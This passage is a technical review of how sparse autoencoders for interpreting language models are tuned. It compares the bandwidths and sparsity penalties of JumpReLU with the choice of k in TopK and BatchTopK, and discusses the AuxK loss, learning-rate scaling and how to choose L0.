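$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\!\big(4\, f_i(x)\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert_2\big)$$

The function tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1. For a decoder column of length one, a latent with value 0.1 adds 0.38$\lambda$ to the penalty, one with value 0.5 adds 0.96$\lambda$, and anything above 1 adds almost exactly $\lambda$. The penalty is therefore close to a count of strong activations, but it increases with the value of weak ones, which gives the encoder's weights a gradient as well.

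A second term, the pre-activation loss, applies a very small penalty to latents below their thresholds. Anthropic found it extremely helpful for reducing the number of dead latents. Anthropic reports values of $\lambda$ around 10 and considers 20 a reasonable default. $\lambda$ rises steadily from zero over the whole run. The recipe adds two numbers to tune, the 4 inside the tanh and the weight of the pre-activation loss (0.000003). The team hasn't extensively ablated its choices.

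Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source training library SAELens, covers both recipes. It describes JumpReLU as possibly better than BatchTopK but perhaps trickier to train. Decode Research finds Anthropic's loss a bit easier to train with, despite its additional hyperparameters, than Google DeepMind's, which needs more tuning and ideally 2 billion or more training tokens. At the speed of the three-hour run, 2 billion tokens would take about two days on one H100, and a badly chosen bandwidth could waste that time.

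### Converting the units

The two bandwidths, 0.001 and 2, can't be compared directly because they are in different units. If every activation doubles, $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$ have to double too for the same examples to fall in the window. The coefficient $\lambda$ on the L0 penalty has to quadruple, because the squared error does.

Google DeepMind scales activation vectors to a length of about 1, while Anthropic scales them to about $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries. For Gemma 2 2B, $n$ is 2,304 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 48, so Google DeepMind's bandwidth of 0.001 becomes 0.048 in Anthropic's units. Anthropic's bandwidth of 2 is about 42 times as wide.

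Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) raised both the bandwidth and the starting threshold to 1.0 for *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, because those values worked better on their data. Their vectors have 768 entries and an average length of 28, almost exactly $\sqrt{768}$, so their units match Anthropic's. The table divides each bandwidth by the typical length of the inputs.

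| Recipe | Input length | Bandwidth as published | Bandwidth ÷ input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Anthropic, 2,304 entries | 48 | 2 | 0.042 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 28 | 1 | 0.036 |
| Decode Research's example of the Google DeepMind loss, 1,024 entries | 32 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

Relative to its inputs, the window in the last row is only about a third as wide as Google DeepMind's. Decode Research's example sets the bandwidth to 0.01, ten times Google DeepMind's value, but it also scales the inputs to $\sqrt{n}$. Decode Research advises users whose L0 fails to fall to increase the bandwidth and possibly the starting threshold. This makes sense if the window is too narrow, and the example's settings may explain some of the loss's reputation for needing more tuning.

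Starting thresholds are just as easy to misread. Anthropic's formulas use the logarithm of the threshold, and the update gives a starting value of 0.1 for that logarithm. Read literally, this means the threshold itself starts at about 1.1. Decode Research's example of the same recipe starts the threshold at 0.1, which is 11 times lower.

Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's bandwidths are not directly comparable, even in the same units, because Google DeepMind's substitute gradient trains only the thresholds. Anthropic lets it flow to all of the SAE's parameters, so its bandwidth also determines which examples near the threshold help to train the encoder. A bandwidth that estimates the threshold's gradient well may not be the best one for training the encoder. Noise alone is unlikely to explain Anthropic's wider window, since its batches are also eight times larger. With both the wider window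 and the larger batches, Anthropic would catch over 300 times as many examples per step as Google DeepMind at the same density.

Google DeepMind tried extending the gradient to the other parameters, but according to the forum discussion this worked less well than training the thresholds alone. That result was for a different penalty, so it doesn't show that Anthropic made the wrong choice. It does mean that converting one team's bandwidth and using it in the other team's loss creates an untested combination.

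### Do the defaults transfer?

The best evidence that these settings transfer is the number of SAEs trained with them. Lieberum and colleagues used the same bandwidth, starting threshold and learning rate for all of the more than 2,000 SAEs in Gemma Scope, which cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model. Activation norms at these sites can differ by several orders of magnitude before scaling. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept all three values for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If the original search had taken 50 runs of the same size as the final ones, it would have added 2.5% to the compute used to train 2,000 SAEs.

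Both collections come from Google DeepMind, but a group at Alibaba has also reused their bandwidth of 0.001. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on three Qwen3 models with that bandwidth and one set of hyperparameters throughout. Most of their SAEs reconstruct activations reasonably well, but those with about 65,000 latents explain relatively little variance in the attention output of layer 2 in the smallest model. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that activations at this early layer are hard to decompose. They may be right, but they used only one bandwidth, and it may have suited this layer badly. Their training details also don't mention scaling the activations, and without scaling, a bandwidth of 0.001 would differ in size relative to the activations at each layer.

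All of this shows that the defaults are good enough to produce usable SAEs on many models. It doesn't show that they are the best values, because reusing a setting doesn't test the alternatives. The defaults may be all a team needs if it just wants a working SAE, but they can skew a paper's comparison of JumpReLU with another design, since the other design could win only because it was tuned.

The evidence for retuning is weaker. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared several SAE designs on language models and image generators. The JumpReLU SAEs did well in many cases, but their stability score, which measures how well the latents' directions can be told apart, ranged from 64 to 98 out of 100 depending on the model. This could be because the settings suited some models better than others. But a variant that also has a threshold for negative pre-activations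 scored above 98 on every model, so the design may be the cause instead.

Different units don't fully explain the larger bandwidth in *SynthSAEBench*. Google DeepMind's 0.001 becomes 0.028 after conversion, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's bandwidth is still 36 times larger. Training length may explain much of the difference. Their SAEs see 200 million examples, a fortieth of the 8 billion in Google DeepMind's comparison, so at the same density a window has to be about 40 times wider to include as many examples over the whole run. The closeness of 36 and 40 could be a coincidence, since the data and the number of latents also differ. But it fits Decode Research's advice that the narrow window needs billions of tokens, and it suggests that a team with a small budget can't simply copy a default from a long run.

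A team that uses Google DeepMind's loss, scales its activations to length one and trains for billions of tokens can probably skip the search over $\varepsilon$ and $\theta$. With shorter runs or a modified loss, it makes sense to plan runs at a few bandwidths, each at more than one sparsity level.

The search over $\lambda$ is harder to avoid. Lieberum and colleagues scaled their activations partly so that $\lambda$ would transfer between layers, but they still swept it to get SAEs at several sparsity levels. In the later collections, McDougall and colleagues and He and colleagues trained towards a chosen L0 instead. McDougall and colleagues also lengthened the warm-up of $\lambda$ from 10,000 steps to 50,000 and added a penalty on latents that activate very often. The bandwidth stayed at 0.001 throughout, but the sparsity settings still needed adjustment.

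## Which tuning does TopK remove, and which does it keep?

TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, so they have no sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ to tune. The activation function fixes the number of active latents at $k$, which avoids the runs that an L1 or JumpReLU SAE may need to reach a particular L0. The experimenter still has to choose $k$ and find a good learning rate. TopK SAEs also usually need an extra loss to keep latents alive, and that loss has three settings of its own.

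### Keeping the largest activations

A TopK SAE computes a pre-activation for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

Here $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a bias that the decoder adds back. The main loss is the reconstruction error alone. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed this kind of autoencoder in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 and GPT-4.

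If fewer than $k$ pre-activations are positive, some of the $k$ largest are negative. Gao and colleagues used a ReLU to set these to zero, but it made no visible difference to their training curves because the $k$ largest were almost always positive. L0 therefore equals $k$ or is very slightly below it.

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, whether it is easy or hard to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal and would have preferred to fix only the average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) did this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. Their method, BatchTopK, pools the pre-activations of all $n$ tokens in a batch and keeps the $n \times k$ largest. One token can then have more active latents than another, but the batch still averages $k$ per token.

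The invented SAE from the first section shows the difference. Suppose $k$ is 2 and "bank" has a second, weak pre-activation of 0.1:

| Token | Positive pre-activations | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 2.1, 0.4 | 2.1, 0.4 | 2.1, 0.4 |
| bank | 1.3, 0.1 | 1.3, 0.1 | 1.3 |
| flooded | 3.0, 0.7, 0.2 | 3.0, 0.7 | 3.0, 0.7, 0.2 |

Both methods keep six activations, so L0 is 2 either way. TopK drops the 0.2 on "flooded" and keeps the weaker 0.1 on "bank". Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, this adds 0.04 to the total error, while BatchTopK adds only 0.01. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK at different values of $k$. Compared with JumpReLU, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better, but it did less damage to the language model's predictions only at $k$ = 16.

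### Converting BatchTopK to a fixed threshold

With BatchTopK, whether a latent is active on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. This is acceptable in training but awkward afterwards, because the same sentence could activate different latents in different batches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives this as the reason for switching to a fixed threshold after training.

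Bussmann and colleagues run several batches through the trained SAE, record the smallest positive activation that survives in each, and use the average as a threshold $\theta$. From then on, the SAE works like a JumpReLU SAE in which all latents share one threshold. In the example above, the smallest surviving activation is 0.2. If two more batches gave 0.25 and 0.3, $\theta$ would be 0.25, and the activation of 0.2 on "flooded" would become zero. So after the conversion, L0 is close to $k$ but not exactly $k$.

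This threshold takes much less tuning than the ones in the previous section. It isn't learned by gradient descent, so it needs no starting value, straight-through estimator or bandwidth. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates it from statistics collected during training, which should make even the separate pass over the data unnecessary.

A plain TopK SAE can switch to a fixed threshold too. Gao and colleagues found that this worked as well as TopK when the resulting L0 was below the training $k$, but reconstruction was worse when L0 was above it.

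### How k is related to λ

*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that minimising the error with a limit of $k$ active latents is equivalent to minimising it with a penalty whose weight $\lambda$ is adjusted until the limit holds. In effect, TopK has a separate $\lambda$ for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch.

Under the earlier rule, an activation is worth keeping if its square exceeds $\lambda$. In the example, BatchTopK keeps 0.2 and drops 0.1, which fits any $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.04. No single $\lambda$ fits TopK's choices, because keeping 0.1 on "bank" requires a $\lambda$ below 0.01 and dropping 0.2 on "flooded" requires one above 0.04.

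This helps to explain why TopK needs no search over runs. Ranking the pre-activations gives the right cut-off for the current inputs at every step, whereas someone tuning $\lambda$ learns only after training whether the value was too high. The ranking need not take much compute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an approximate algorithm that was much faster than exact TopK and gave similar results.

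### What the 2024 claim says

Gao and colleagues list four benefits of TopK, one of which concerns tuning. TopK allows "setting the L0 directly, as opposed to tuning an L1 coefficient λ". They kept this sentence in the version published at ICLR 2025. They don't claim that TopK SAEs need no tuning.

The narrower claim is right, and their own baselines show how hard $\lambda$ can be to tune. For one baseline, they trained SAEs with an L1 penalty and ProLU, an activation function similar to JumpReLU, sweeping six L1 coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.02 and three learning rates. In the version with a straight-through estimator, every SAE had an L0 below 25, even at small coefficients. Someone who wanted an L0 of 64 could run the full grid of 18 combinations without reaching it, whereas with TopK they would set $k$ to 64.

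TopK also hits its target L0 on repeated runs. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared TopK with their own design, the AEN-SAE, which combines an L1 penalty that varies between latents with a penalty on squared activations. On Pythia-70M, TopK had an L0 of exactly 16.0 or 32.0 with all three seeds, while the AEN-SAEs chosen to match had average L0s of 18.2 and 33.9. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, Chaudhry and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ towards targets of 32, 64 and 128, but the AEN-SAEs still missed slightly, with L0s of 34.5, 68.8 and 125.8.

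Without $\lambda$, TopK also avoids its warm-up and the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised $\lambda$ gradually over the first 40 million tokens for every design except TopK. To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues froze each SAE's decoder and its choice of active latents, then calculated which values of those latents would give the best reconstruction. These values were larger on average than the encoder's for ReLU SAEs, as one would expect from an L1 penalty, but not for TopK SAEs. Fixing the length of the decoder's columns also becomes optional, since there is no penalty that training could reduce by rescaling. Gao and colleagues still fixed it because this lowered the error slightly.

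TopK also makes all the other settings easier to tune. In an L1 SAE, changing the learning rate also changes L0, so a lower error at one learning rate may only mean that more latents are active. A fair comparison needs a grid of learning rates and L1 coefficients, such as the 20 combinations for Gao and colleagues' ReLU baseline. TopK fixes L0, so someone who wants a particular L0 can try the four learning rates from that grid in four runs and keep the one with the lowest error.

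### What the AuxK loss adds

The main new work with TopK is preventing dead latents. A latent outside the top $k$ has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the main loss. If it never makes the top $k$ again, it stays dead. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes this as a failure mode that TopK introduces, although L1 SAEs also have dead latents.

The usual remedy is Gao and colleagues' AuxK loss, which trains dead latents on whatever the live ones missed. First, the SAE reconstructs $x$ as usual and leaves an error $e = x - \hat{x}$. Next, it takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations and uses only those to form a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error. The full loss is

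$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

The AuxK loss gives dead latents a gradient, so they may become useful enough to enter the top $k$. It introduces three settings: the number of dead latents to use, typically 512; the loss weight $\alpha$, typically 1/32; and the number of tokens a latent must go without activating before it counts as dead, typically 10 million. It also adds about 10% to training compute, much less than one extra run would use.

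If these three settings needed a careful search, TopK might save nothing. Gao and colleagues write that training is "generally not extremely sensitive" to the number of dead latents and the weight. They give this as a general observation rather than a measured result, and it doesn't cover the 10-million-token window.

Later use is some evidence that training is not very sensitive to the AuxK settings. "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" recommends that the AuxK loss use a number of dead latents close to half the length of the activation vector, rounded to a power of two. For Gemma 2 9B, whose residual-stream vectors have 3,584 entries, that would be 2,048. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 512, and their TopK SAEs still had few dead latents. They also found that the AuxK loss improved reconstruction only slightly at a given L0, so the exact settings probably didn't matter much there.

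Leaving the loss out entirely is riskier. Chaudhry and colleagues trained their TopK baseline without it, partly to equalise compute between designs, and at least 80% of the latents were dead on Llama 3.1 8B.

Some projects handle dead latents in another way, which needs its own settings. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) trains a BatchTopK SAE with $k$ = 64 on a model that designs molecules, and notes that this leaves no L1 coefficient to tune. But it also reinitializes latents that were silent for a whole pass over the data. It does this every 10 passes, starting at pass 20, and reinitializes at most 2% of the latents each time. These four settings may all be sensible defaults, but testing alternatives would require extra runs.

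### Initialisation and the learning rate

Gao and colleagues' other measure against dead latents is to start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the same direction that it writes. This also substantially reduced the reconstruction error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues started every design this way, so the step isn't specific to TopK, and it has no number to tune. Gao and colleagues also scaled the encoder so that the first reconstructions had the same size as the inputs, but this had no effect alongside the transposed start and made results slightly worse on its own.

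The learning rate is harder to settle with one default, because the best value depends on the number of latents. Gao and colleagues found that the largest learning rate at which training still converges, $\eta_{\max}$, falls with the number of latents $n$:

$$\eta_{\max} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

An SAE with 32 times as many latents therefore needs a learning-rate limit about 5.7 times lower. The best learning rate was also about four times smaller for training to convergence than for getting the lowest error from a fixed amount of compute.

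Gao and colleagues plot this relationship for 42 runs, with seven learning rates at each of six sizes from 2,048 to 65,536 latents. The runs took about 95 billion tokens in total to converge, more than twice the 40 billion used for the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4. But small SAEs need much less compute per token, so all 42 runs together used less than 1% of the large run's compute, estimated roughly as tokens times latents. The rule is valuable because it lets a team search at these small sizes and extrapolate, as Gao and colleagues did, instead of repeating the search at full size.

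The extrapolation may still be inaccurate. Gao and colleagues describe their learning-rate sweeps as coarse and the fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4. They also needed gradient clipping, a limit on the size of each update's gradient, to train at high learning rates on GPT-4, which they hadn't needed on GPT-2 small.

Other projects don't always follow the rule. Chaudhry and colleagues went from 4,096 latents on Pythia-70M to 131,072 on Llama 3.1 8B, a factor of 32, but only halved the learning rate. This doesn't contradict the rule, because their first learning rate may have been well below the limit. But Gao and colleagues noticed informally that lower learning rates helped reduce dead latents, so the missing AuxK loss may not be the only reason the Llama baseline had so many.

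Most of the optimiser's other settings seem to require little tuning. Gao and colleagues found no major benefit from tuning Adam's momentum settings or the rate at which they averaged the weights over time. Batch size had little effect on the final error when they trained to convergence with suitable settings, but it mattered when compute was limited.

The table compares the settings of the three families. The last column reflects the evidence in this and the previous two sections.

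| Setting | L1 | JumpReLU | TopK and BatchTopK | Does a default transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity coefficient λ | Yes | Yes | No | Only as a starting point |
| Warm-up of λ | Usually | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Number of active latents k | No | No | Yes | Not needed for a chosen L0 |
| Starting threshold and bandwidth | No | Yes | No | Yes, for long runs on scaled activations |
| Threshold after training | No | Learned in training | BatchTopK only, calculated | No tuning needed |
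| Treatment of dead latents | Resampling, or a recipe that avoids it | None, or a small extra penalty | Usually AuxK, with three settings | Probably, for AuxK |
| Starting weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learning rate | Yes | Yes | Yes | For TopK, a scaling rule more than a fixed value |

The JumpReLU column describes the standard losses. Some versions of JumpReLU accept a target L0 instead, so TopK isn't the only design that lets the experimenter choose L0.

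### Grids of k and grids of λ

TopK doesn't reduce the number of SAEs a paper must train to plot a trade-off curve. Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept $k$ for TopK just as they swept $\lambda$ for JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. One part of their study used 154 SAEs, with five or six sparsity levels for each design, including TopK, at each of nine places in the model.

Chaudhry and colleagues' grids for Pythia-70M are even less favourable to TopK at first sight:

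| Design | Values in the grid | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | Six values of k | 6 |
| Standard L1 | Five values of λ | 5 |
| L1 plus a squared penalty | Three of λ, four of the second coefficient | 12 |
| L1 with a weight for each latent | Three of λ, twelve combinations of other settings | 36 |
| AEN-SAE | Three of λ, up to 48 combinations of other settings | 72 to 144 |

(The range in the last row arises because two lists of values contain a repeated entry, which may be a misprint.)

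The TopK grid has six runs and the $\lambda$ grid has five, but only the TopK grid let the experimenters know beforehand where the SAEs would fall on the curve. The values of $k$ double from 8 to 256, which spaces the SAEs evenly, while the $\lambda$ values, from 0.0005 to 0.05, gave no such guide. In the grid for L1 plus a squared penalty, the resulting SAEs had L0s above 200, which is of little use for comparing SAEs at 16 or 32. TopK therefore removes the runs needed to find a usable range of $\lambda$ and the runs that land outside the range of interest, but it still requires the runs that make up the curve.

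Not every user of the AEN-SAE would need to run its long grid. Chaudhry and colleagues fixed its other settings on Pythia-70M and reused them on Llama 3.1 8B, where they tuned only $\lambda$. They acknowledge that tuning $\lambda$ is "less direct" than choosing $k$, which is somewhat more credible because they are arguing for a design with a penalty. However, their TopK grid has only one dimension because they left out the AuxK loss and used a fixed learning rate, so a TopK baseline tuned as thoroughly as the AEN-SAE would have needed more runs.

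Some studies vary $k$ to measure its effect. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines whether a latent that responds to a sentence also responds to a paraphrase of it. With TopK, a latent can stop responding because its own pre-activation has fallen too low or because other latents now rank above it. The study trains SAEs at three widths and three values of $k$, with three seeds each, for a total of 27 runs. No method of setting L0 could remove these runs, because they measure what happens when $k$ changes.

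### Penalties added back to TopK

TopK fixes how many latents are active but puts no direct pressure on the activations it discards. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, argue that such pressure could make latents easier to interpret, and they test two penalties on TopK SAEs trained on image models. The first is an L1 penalty on activations outside the top $k$, which encourages a latent to stay near zero unless it is among the most important for that image. The second penalises the ratio of the activations' L1 norm (the sum of their sizes) to their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), which concentrates activity in fewer latents. Both ignore latents outside the top $k$ on every image in the batch, because penalising those would tend to kill them.

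Adding a penalty to TopK brings back the search for a penalty weight, $\lambda$. Jacquier and colleagues chose $\lambda$ separately for each combination of three image models, two datasets and three values of $k$. That makes 18 searches for each of the two penalties, or 36 in total. They don't say how many values they tried. If they tried four per search, the searches took 144 runs, compared with 18 to train one unpenalised TopK SAE for each combination. The penalty also brings back a warm-up, since it starts only after 10 of the 50 passes over the data.

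Jacquier and colleagues respond that the gains don't depend on the exact value of $\lambda$. They show this for one dataset at $k$ = 64, where interpretability improves over a wide range of $\lambda$ for all three models. That suggests a coarse search is enough within one setting, but the chosen values suggest that no single value works across settings. They range from 0.00008 to 0.001 for the L1 penalty, and from 0.0002 to 0.02, a factor of 100, for the ratio penalty. They also don't change predictably with $k$. For the image model CLIP on the ImageNet dataset, the chosen weight of the ratio penalty was 0.001 at $k$ = 32, 0.007 at 64 and 0.003 at 128. Some of this variation may be noise, because when a wide range of values works well, which one is chosen depends partly on chance.

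The benefit of the L1 penalty also varies between models. The main interpretability score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to each other. At $k$ = 32 on ImageNet, the penalty raised this score from 0.346 to 0.474 for one model but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for another, with reconstruction about the same in both cases. Someone working with a model like the second could reasonably skip the penalty and the search.

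In this work $k$, not the new $\lambda$, still sets L0, so it doesn't contradict the claim by Gao and colleagues. With $\lambda$ at zero, the design is an ordinary TopK SAE. But the work shows that omitting the penalty was partly a choice about how much to optimise. Researchers who want more interpretable latents may decide that some of the tuning TopK removed is worth doing.

### Is k just another hyperparameter?

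Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make the bluntest objection in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* They start from a general loss with two coefficients, one for the sparsity penalty and one for a penalty on large decoder weights. The second penalty closes the decoder loophole described earlier. Fixing the size of the decoder's weights or using TopK also closes it, but Lu and colleagues say these approaches are "effectively substituting one form of hyperparameter for another". They are arguing for their own design, which is meant to avoid sensitive hyperparameters.

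TopK still has a hyperparameter to tune, $k$, which affects both reconstruction and interpretability. The AuxK settings also have to be chosen.

However, the objection is overstated when the decoder's column lengths are fixed. The usual method sets every length to one, and no runs are needed to try other lengths, because changing the length is equivalent to rescaling $\lambda$. With columns of length two, the latents would be half as large for the same output and an L1 penalty would be half as strong, so doubling $\lambda$ would give the same SAE.

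TopK still requires choosing $k$, but $k$ replaces both coefficients in the loss and is much easier to set. Doubling all the activations changes the effect of an L1 coefficient, but it doesn't change the ranking of the latents, so the top $k$ stay the same. A $k$ of 64 gives an L0 of about 64 at any layer, in any model and at any learning rate, as long as enough pre-activations are positive.

How many runs this saves depends on what the experimenter knows at the start. If the other settings are already good, someone who wants an L0 of 64 needs one run with TopK and perhaps four with an L1 penalty, as in the invented search earlier. Someone who wants a curve with six points needs six runs with TopK. With a penalty, they need six plus any that miss the intended range. But someone who doesn't know which L0 is best may have to train and evaluate SAEs at several values of $k$, so Lu and colleagues'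 objection is nearly right in that case.

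## Is there a right number of active latents, and must it be found by a sweep?

With TopK, anyone can train an SAE with an L0 of 64 on the first attempt, but that only helps if 64 is a good choice. Most papers treat L0 as a free choice between better reconstruction and easier interpretation. In *Sparse but Wrong* (ICML 2026), David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue instead that a model's activations have a true L0, the average number of features active on an input, and that an SAE trained at a different L0 learns wrong latents. If they are right, TopK users still have to search for a good hyperparameter value, but for $k$ instead of $\lambda$.

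### Why a low k mixes features

In a small example from their proof, a model has two features at right angles, and the SAE may use only one latent per input. The first feature is active alone on 40% of inputs, both are active on another 40%, and neither is active on the remaining 20%. Every active feature has the value 1.

An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs the first group exactly. On the second group it has to leave out a feature, which gives an error of 1, so the average error is 0.4. Now tilt the first latent towards the second feature, in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4. The error rises to 0.31 on the first group but falls to 0.08 on the second, and the average is only 0.15. The tilted latent describes the model less accurately, yet training prefers it. (Turning the second latent into an even mixture of both features would do better still. The error would be zero, and the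 second feature would have no latent of its own.)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for a simplified TopK SAE. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use, a small tilt away from the correct directions always lowers the error. Training therefore moves away from the correct solution even if it starts there. This happened in their toy model with five features and a true L0 of 2, where one feature was correlated with the other four. When they started a BatchTopK SAE at the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for those four features all came to include some of the fifth.

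The proof and the experiments don't match perfectly. The proof requires only that features sometimes occur together for them to mix, but in the experiments uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated features mixed with a minus sign. A likely reason is that the proof leaves out the SAE's biases. A bias can supply the average amount of each missing feature, so mixing helps only when a latent adds features that accompany it more often than average or subtracts those that accompany it less often. Negative correlations are very common in language, so in the paper's example, the latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of the Harry Potter feature.

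Their main toy model has 50 features in 100 dimensions. The most common feature is active on about 35% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. The features are randomly correlated, and the true L0 is 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0. At 11, the SAE learned every feature. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At 18, many latents were still correct but not all, probably because an SAE with more active latents than it needs can reach a low error in several ways.

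They then built an SAE by hand from the correct directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its error was much higher than that of the trained SAE. An earlier post about a 20-feature model, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, reports the same effect at an L0 only slightly too low:

| Toy model | True L0 | L0 of the SAE | Error with correct latents | Error with trained latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
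| 20 features | 5 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 50 features | 11 | 5 | 4.88 | 2.73 |

When L0 is too low, a design that mixes the true features therefore has lower reconstruction error than one that finds them, and would look better on a trade-off curve. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post that accompanies the paper, gives an extreme case in which latents trained at an L0 of 1 had almost no relation to the true features but still had lower error than latents that matched them.

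This also makes choosing a learning rate by the lowest error at a fixed $k$ a less reliable shortcut. If $k$ is too low, the SAE with the lowest error may just be the one that mixes features most effectively.

A $k$ that is too low is also hard to correct later. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE still learned the correct features, but many latents stayed wrong when they raised it from 2 to 11. If $k$ was too low, starting a new run is therefore probably better than continuing the old one.

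### A measure that needs no list of features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed a measure that works without one. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions should be more alike. They therefore average the similarity of all pairs of decoder columns:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(W_{\text{dec},i},\, W_{\text{dec},j})\big|$$

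Here $n$ is the number of latents, and the cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Suppose two latents should be at right angles, but each contains the same third feature with a weight of 0.3. Their cosine is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the 50-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest near 11 when the team represented the features in 40 dimensions, which made the true directions overlap too.

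In their first test on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens per run and three seeds for each L0. They scored the SAEs on more than 100 probing tasks, in which a simple classifier predicts a label from a few latents. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply at low L0. The elbow, the bend just before that rise, was at an L0 of about 200, and the probing scores peaked there too.

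$c_{\text{dec}}$ is less helpful above the elbow. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but the Gemma curve was almost flat over a wide range of L0 that included its lowest point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using $c_{\text{dec}}$ to rule out clearly wrong L0 values, especially low ones, and combining it with other tests when they are available. They think it is most useful in fields such as biology, where there may be no labelled tasks for testing an SAE.

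Averaging over all pairs may be part of the problem. An SAE with 32,768 latents has 537 million pairs, and random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.017. If 1% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.09 because of a shared feature, the average would rise by less than 0.001.

The measure works only on trained SAEs, so finding the elbow takes a sweep over L0, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's method for adjusting L0 during training worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on real ones. At the speed of Chanin's Gemma runs in the first section, training on 500 million tokens takes about five hours. Eight values of $k$ with one seed each would take 40 hours for one layer, and 1,040 hours for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only a few layers because sweeping every layer was too expensive.

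TopK saves runs compared with an L1 penalty because it reaches a target L0 on the first attempt. But if the target is unknown, the sweep to find it could take more runs than TopK saves.

### Could 200 be a default?

If the elbow were always near 200, later users could skip the sweep. Some evidence points that way. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, after a billion tokens of training, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at about 200 for BatchTopK and at 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tests its own design at $k$ = 40, 80, 160 and 320. The SAEs with $k$ = 320 scored best on a set of probing tasks in every setting, but not always on SAEBench, a broader benchmark.

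Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, have a lower L0, below 100. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses published Gemma Scope SAEs and picks the one with an L0 closest to 100 at each layer. A convention like this makes a sweep unnecessary, but 100 is half the estimate for layer 12.

The best L0 also depends on the number of latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because that is the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The figure of 200 comes from SAEs of one width on two fairly small models. A team that tunes $k$ on a narrow SAE may choose a value that is too low for a wide one, and there is no established rule for extrapolating $k$ like the one for the learning rate.

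*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, SAEs of increasing width recover more and more of the most common true features, provided the sparsity limit is right. This limit is the largest number of features active on any input, not the average, so it stays the same at every width. In the paper's simulations, the choice of $k$ mattered, but it did not have to be exact. If the same holds for real models, a coarse sweep with values such as 100, 200 and 400 might be enough.

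A single L0 probably doesn't suit every latent, either. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that some latents were purer than at 200 while others were more mixed. They attribute this to BatchTopK applying the same cut-off to all latents, so that L0 can be too high for some and too low for others.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, has 16,384 artificial features and a true L0 of 34. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on it, at L0s from 15 to 45. A higher L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but raise more false alarms. The best F1 score at any L0, which combines both kinds of mistake, was about 0.88, against 0.97 for classifiers trained with the correct labels. They used an L0 of 25 for later tests, judging it a good setting for most designs.

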